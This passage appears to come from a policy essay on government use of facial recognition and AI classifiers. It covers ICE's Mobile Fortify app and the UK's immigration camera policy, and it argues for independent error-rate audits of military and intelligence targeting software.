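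No published figure shows how often the app is wrong on the street. In one known case, it misidentified a woman twice, according to a 404 Media report cited in Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026).

ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, says the app speeds up arrests and has led to fewer detentions of people with legal status. The second claim is plausible, since a quick search could clear a visa holder who has left their papers at home. Testing it would require comparing the number of wrongful detentions with and without the app.

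Accounts conflict on how officers treat the app's matches. According to La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes*, the department says officers must confirm results by other means and never use them as the sole or principal basis for enforcement. But the *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC and its allies, objects that ICE treats a match as definitive, whereas CBP checks identity documents if there is a problem with a match. A log of what officers did after each match would help show which account is right. Records quoted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are* say the app cannot "verify" an identity.

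The department classes the app as high-impact, but also says its results are never a principal basis for action. If that is true, the app arguably falls outside the budget office's definition of high-impact, and the department could use its assurance to avoid the minimum practices. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they had adopted those practices, which include a written assessment. In June, La Nación reported that the department was still analysing the app's effects.

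People cannot refuse a facial scan by ICE agents, and the government keeps their photographs for 15 years regardless of citizenship, according to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*.

Local police working under ICE's authority would receive less information than ICE agents do. According to the ICE document described in Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, an officer who scans someone would receive a text message with either an instruction not to detain the person or a reference code for contacting ICE. An officer who receives only a code has no second photograph to compare, and so cannot carry out even the weakest form of human review at that point.

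About 1,300 agencies take part in the programme that gives local police these powers. The document lists a September 2025 launch date, which suggests that some agencies already use the app, according to Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). Clare Garvie of New York University told the broadcaster that the document "raises more questions than I think it answers". Just Futures Law could not determine which departments, if any, were using the app, and noted that it was no longer in Google's app store.

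Illinois and Chicago sued the department in January 2026, arguing that the app goes far beyond the biometric collection Congress has allowed, according to Dnews' *Πώς η ICE συλλαμβάνει κόσμο με αναγνώριση προσώπου στο κινητό*. That argument doesn't depend on the app's accuracy. The same month, House Democrats introduced a bill to ban the app except at ports of entry. A broader proposal, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, would also delete the data already collected and let people sue, according to EPIC. Neither has become law, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers and could reintroduce them.

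Meanwhile, the department has removed its general facial recognition policy from its public website, as Biometric Update reported in *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*.

### Britain's immigration cameras

In February 2026 the UK's Immigration Enforcement command limited its use of live facial recognition to finding people who had returned in breach of deportation orders or were wanted on warrants for immigration crimes, according to the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026). A new version of the policy, dated 8 October, extends its use to "general immigration enforcement". Watchlists could now include people who overstayed a visa or entered without permission, some of whom have committed only civil breaches, according to Eastern Eye's *UK immigration crackdown*. Cameras could be placed at transport hubs and busy public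 events. The policy excludes under-18s from watchlists. The Home Office says it is considering further trials but has given no timetable for a national rollout.

The evidence so far comes from the port of Holyhead. The February 2026 deployments there raised the total since November 2025 to 10,264 faces and two alerts, neither of them wrong, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). The records also list two arrests or other disposals on 25 February from deployments with no alerts, but don't explain them. Officers may have stopped those people for reasons unrelated to the cameras.

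The Home Office argues that cameras would reduce repeated visits to homes and workplaces. This is a serious argument that the cameras are necessary, because a raid on a family's home is more intrusive for that family than a few seconds in front of a camera. But it only supports using cameras to look for people whom officers would otherwise visit, and it doesn't settle whether finding an overstayer justifies scanning everyone in a railway station. In Glukhin v. Russia, the European Court of Human Rights did not accept that a minor offence justified using facial recognition.

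The legal basis is also weaker for civil cases. The October policy puts civil immigration work under general data protection law and criminal work under the law enforcement part of the Data Protection Act, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Only the law enforcement part contains the phrase "strictly necessary". General data protection law has its own necessity conditions, but a force scanning for overstayers would not have to meet the stricter wording. In its earlier *IE Facial Recognition Legal Mandate*, the Home Office relied on implied powers because no immigration statute expressly authorises the cameras.

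The policy forbids enforcement action based solely on an alert. This protects people from wrong matches more than from wrong records. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, pointed to past errors in electronic visa records. If a woman's visa is valid but the database lists it as expired, the camera may recognise her correctly and an officer comparing the two photographs will confirm the match, so her case would not be counted in the false positive rate.

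Home Office documents also name the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner as an outside overseer. The commissioner, William Webster, told Liberty Investigates that nobody had consulted him and that immigration use was outside his remit. The other overseer the documents name is the data protection regulator, the ICO. The government's planned law would cover police and "other public bodies, for law enforcement and limited safeguarding purposes", according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. The drafting will determine whether that includes a search for someone who has broken no criminal law.

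### One tower, three users

Suppose a camera tower overlooks a border, and its software labels each person as armed or unarmed. It correctly labels 90% of armed people and wrongly labels 2% of unarmed people as armed. If 1,000 people pass in a month and five are armed, it will label about 24 as armed, of whom about 20 are unarmed.

If border police in an EU country use the tower, it falls under the AI Act's high-risk list, which includes systems that authorities use to detect or recognise people in border control but not a school's gun detector. From December 2027 the supplier must declare the software's accuracy and make human oversight possible. The two-person rule for face matches won't apply, because the tower doesn't identify anyone by name. Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a patrol may approach a flagged figure but may not shoot because of the label. In the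 United States, the budget office's minimum practices apply if the label is a principal basis for what agents do.

If soldiers take over the tower, the duties depend on their task. Soldiers who help to catch smugglers in peacetime are doing police work, and human rights law still limits their use of force. The AI Act also applies unless the government can show that the system is used exclusively for military or national security purposes. A tower that watches for both invaders and smugglers would not qualify for that exemption. American rules depend more on the system itself. Once the army connects the tower to its command network, the tower may count as a national security system. The minimum practices would then no longer apply, even if the soldiers did exactly the same work as the border agents.

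If the tower guides an armed drone crew in a war, neither the AI Act nor the American memorandum applies. The crew must verify that each person is a lawful target and treat them as a civilian if there is doubt. Even correctly labelling people as armed or unarmed would not settle this, since shepherds and guards may carry rifles and a fighter may be unarmed. Because the crew chooses each target, Directive 3000.09 treats the drone as semi-autonomous and exempts it from senior review. A state bound by Article 36 should review the software if it counts as part of a weapon, but nobody has to publish how many of the 24 flagged people were unarmed.

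A gun mounted on the tower would expose another gap. In September's UN talks on autonomous weapons, states narrowed the text from all international law to the law of war, which applies in armed conflict, according to Human Rights Watch. A treaty on those terms might not cover a police gun that fired by itself at a peaceful border, where human rights law would have to govern its use.

### The case for auditing military and intelligence systems

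The tower's errors are the same whoever uses it, but the duty to count them is weakest for the drone crew, who can do the most harm. The case for extending error-rate audits to armed forces starts from their existing duty to verify targets as far as is feasible. The reported check on a sample of Lavender's list suggests that counting errors is feasible. The people who run a system have reasons to keep it in service, so someone else should count its errors. Intelligence agencies that use software to choose whom to watch or detain can make the same kinds of mistakes.

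Supporters of military AI should want such a count too, since they often argue that software makes fewer mistakes than exhausted analysts. An auditor could test this by giving the same cases to both and reporting their scores.

#### Secrecy

Using auditors with security clearance could avoid most of the risk of revealing the system's weaknesses to an enemy. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is an existing model. The commissioner inspects the intelligence agencies' surveillance, reads secret files and publishes yearly totals of their errors, and must also tell a person about a serious error that affected them if that is in the public interest. The EU's passenger screening is another precedent, because officials disclosed how many matches were wrong without revealing which travel patterns had triggered them.

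The public cannot check the work of security-cleared auditors. An audit that ends in a rating such as "reasonable" would be of little use. Auditors should tell legislators how many cases they examined, how many were wrong and how many remain unresolved, even if the legislators have to read the figures in a closed room.

#### Enemies who adapt

Wanted people sometimes hide their faces, but an enemy army will study a classifier and try to defeat it. An error rate measured last year may therefore be out of date, which is a good reason to repeat tests often and not rely on a single one.

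Planted cases make that practical. Suppose testers send 50 vehicles they know to be civilian past the sensors every month, and the software normally mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones. The auditor raises an alarm after three or more mistakes in a month. Now suppose the enemy starts disguising its trucks as delivery vans, and the software, after retraining, misidentifies 10% of civilian vehicles. The alarm would then sound in 89% of months, compared with 8% at the normal error rate.

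Such a test finds only the kinds of failure that the testers thought to include. Armies can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by paying a separate team to try to fool the system without telling its operators how.

#### No reliable record of the truth

The hardest objection is that an army's strike reports often repeat the original misidentification. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon at first said the target was a threat. Reporters established in less than two weeks that he was an aid worker, but they could visit his family and obtain security camera footage. They might not have been able to do either in a besieged town, so known cases probably understate the total.

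Auditors can report the share of wrong targets as a range, as they could with unresolved face matches. Better records would narrow the range, so an army that wants a narrower one has a reason to keep them.

Planted cases also give auditors known correct answers, which they lack on a battlefield. Britain's immigration officers use a simple version, the "Blue Watchlist", which lists staff who walk past the cameras so that the operators can count misses. For targeting software, auditors could insert files on people they know to be civilians, then count how many the software marks as targets and how many of those the reviewers approve. The files would need a safeguard to keep planted names from being passed to a weapon.

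The audit measures how often the software mistakes civilians for fighters. The share of people it marks as fighters who really are fighters also depends on how common fighters are in the district, which the auditor cannot know and the commander has to judge.
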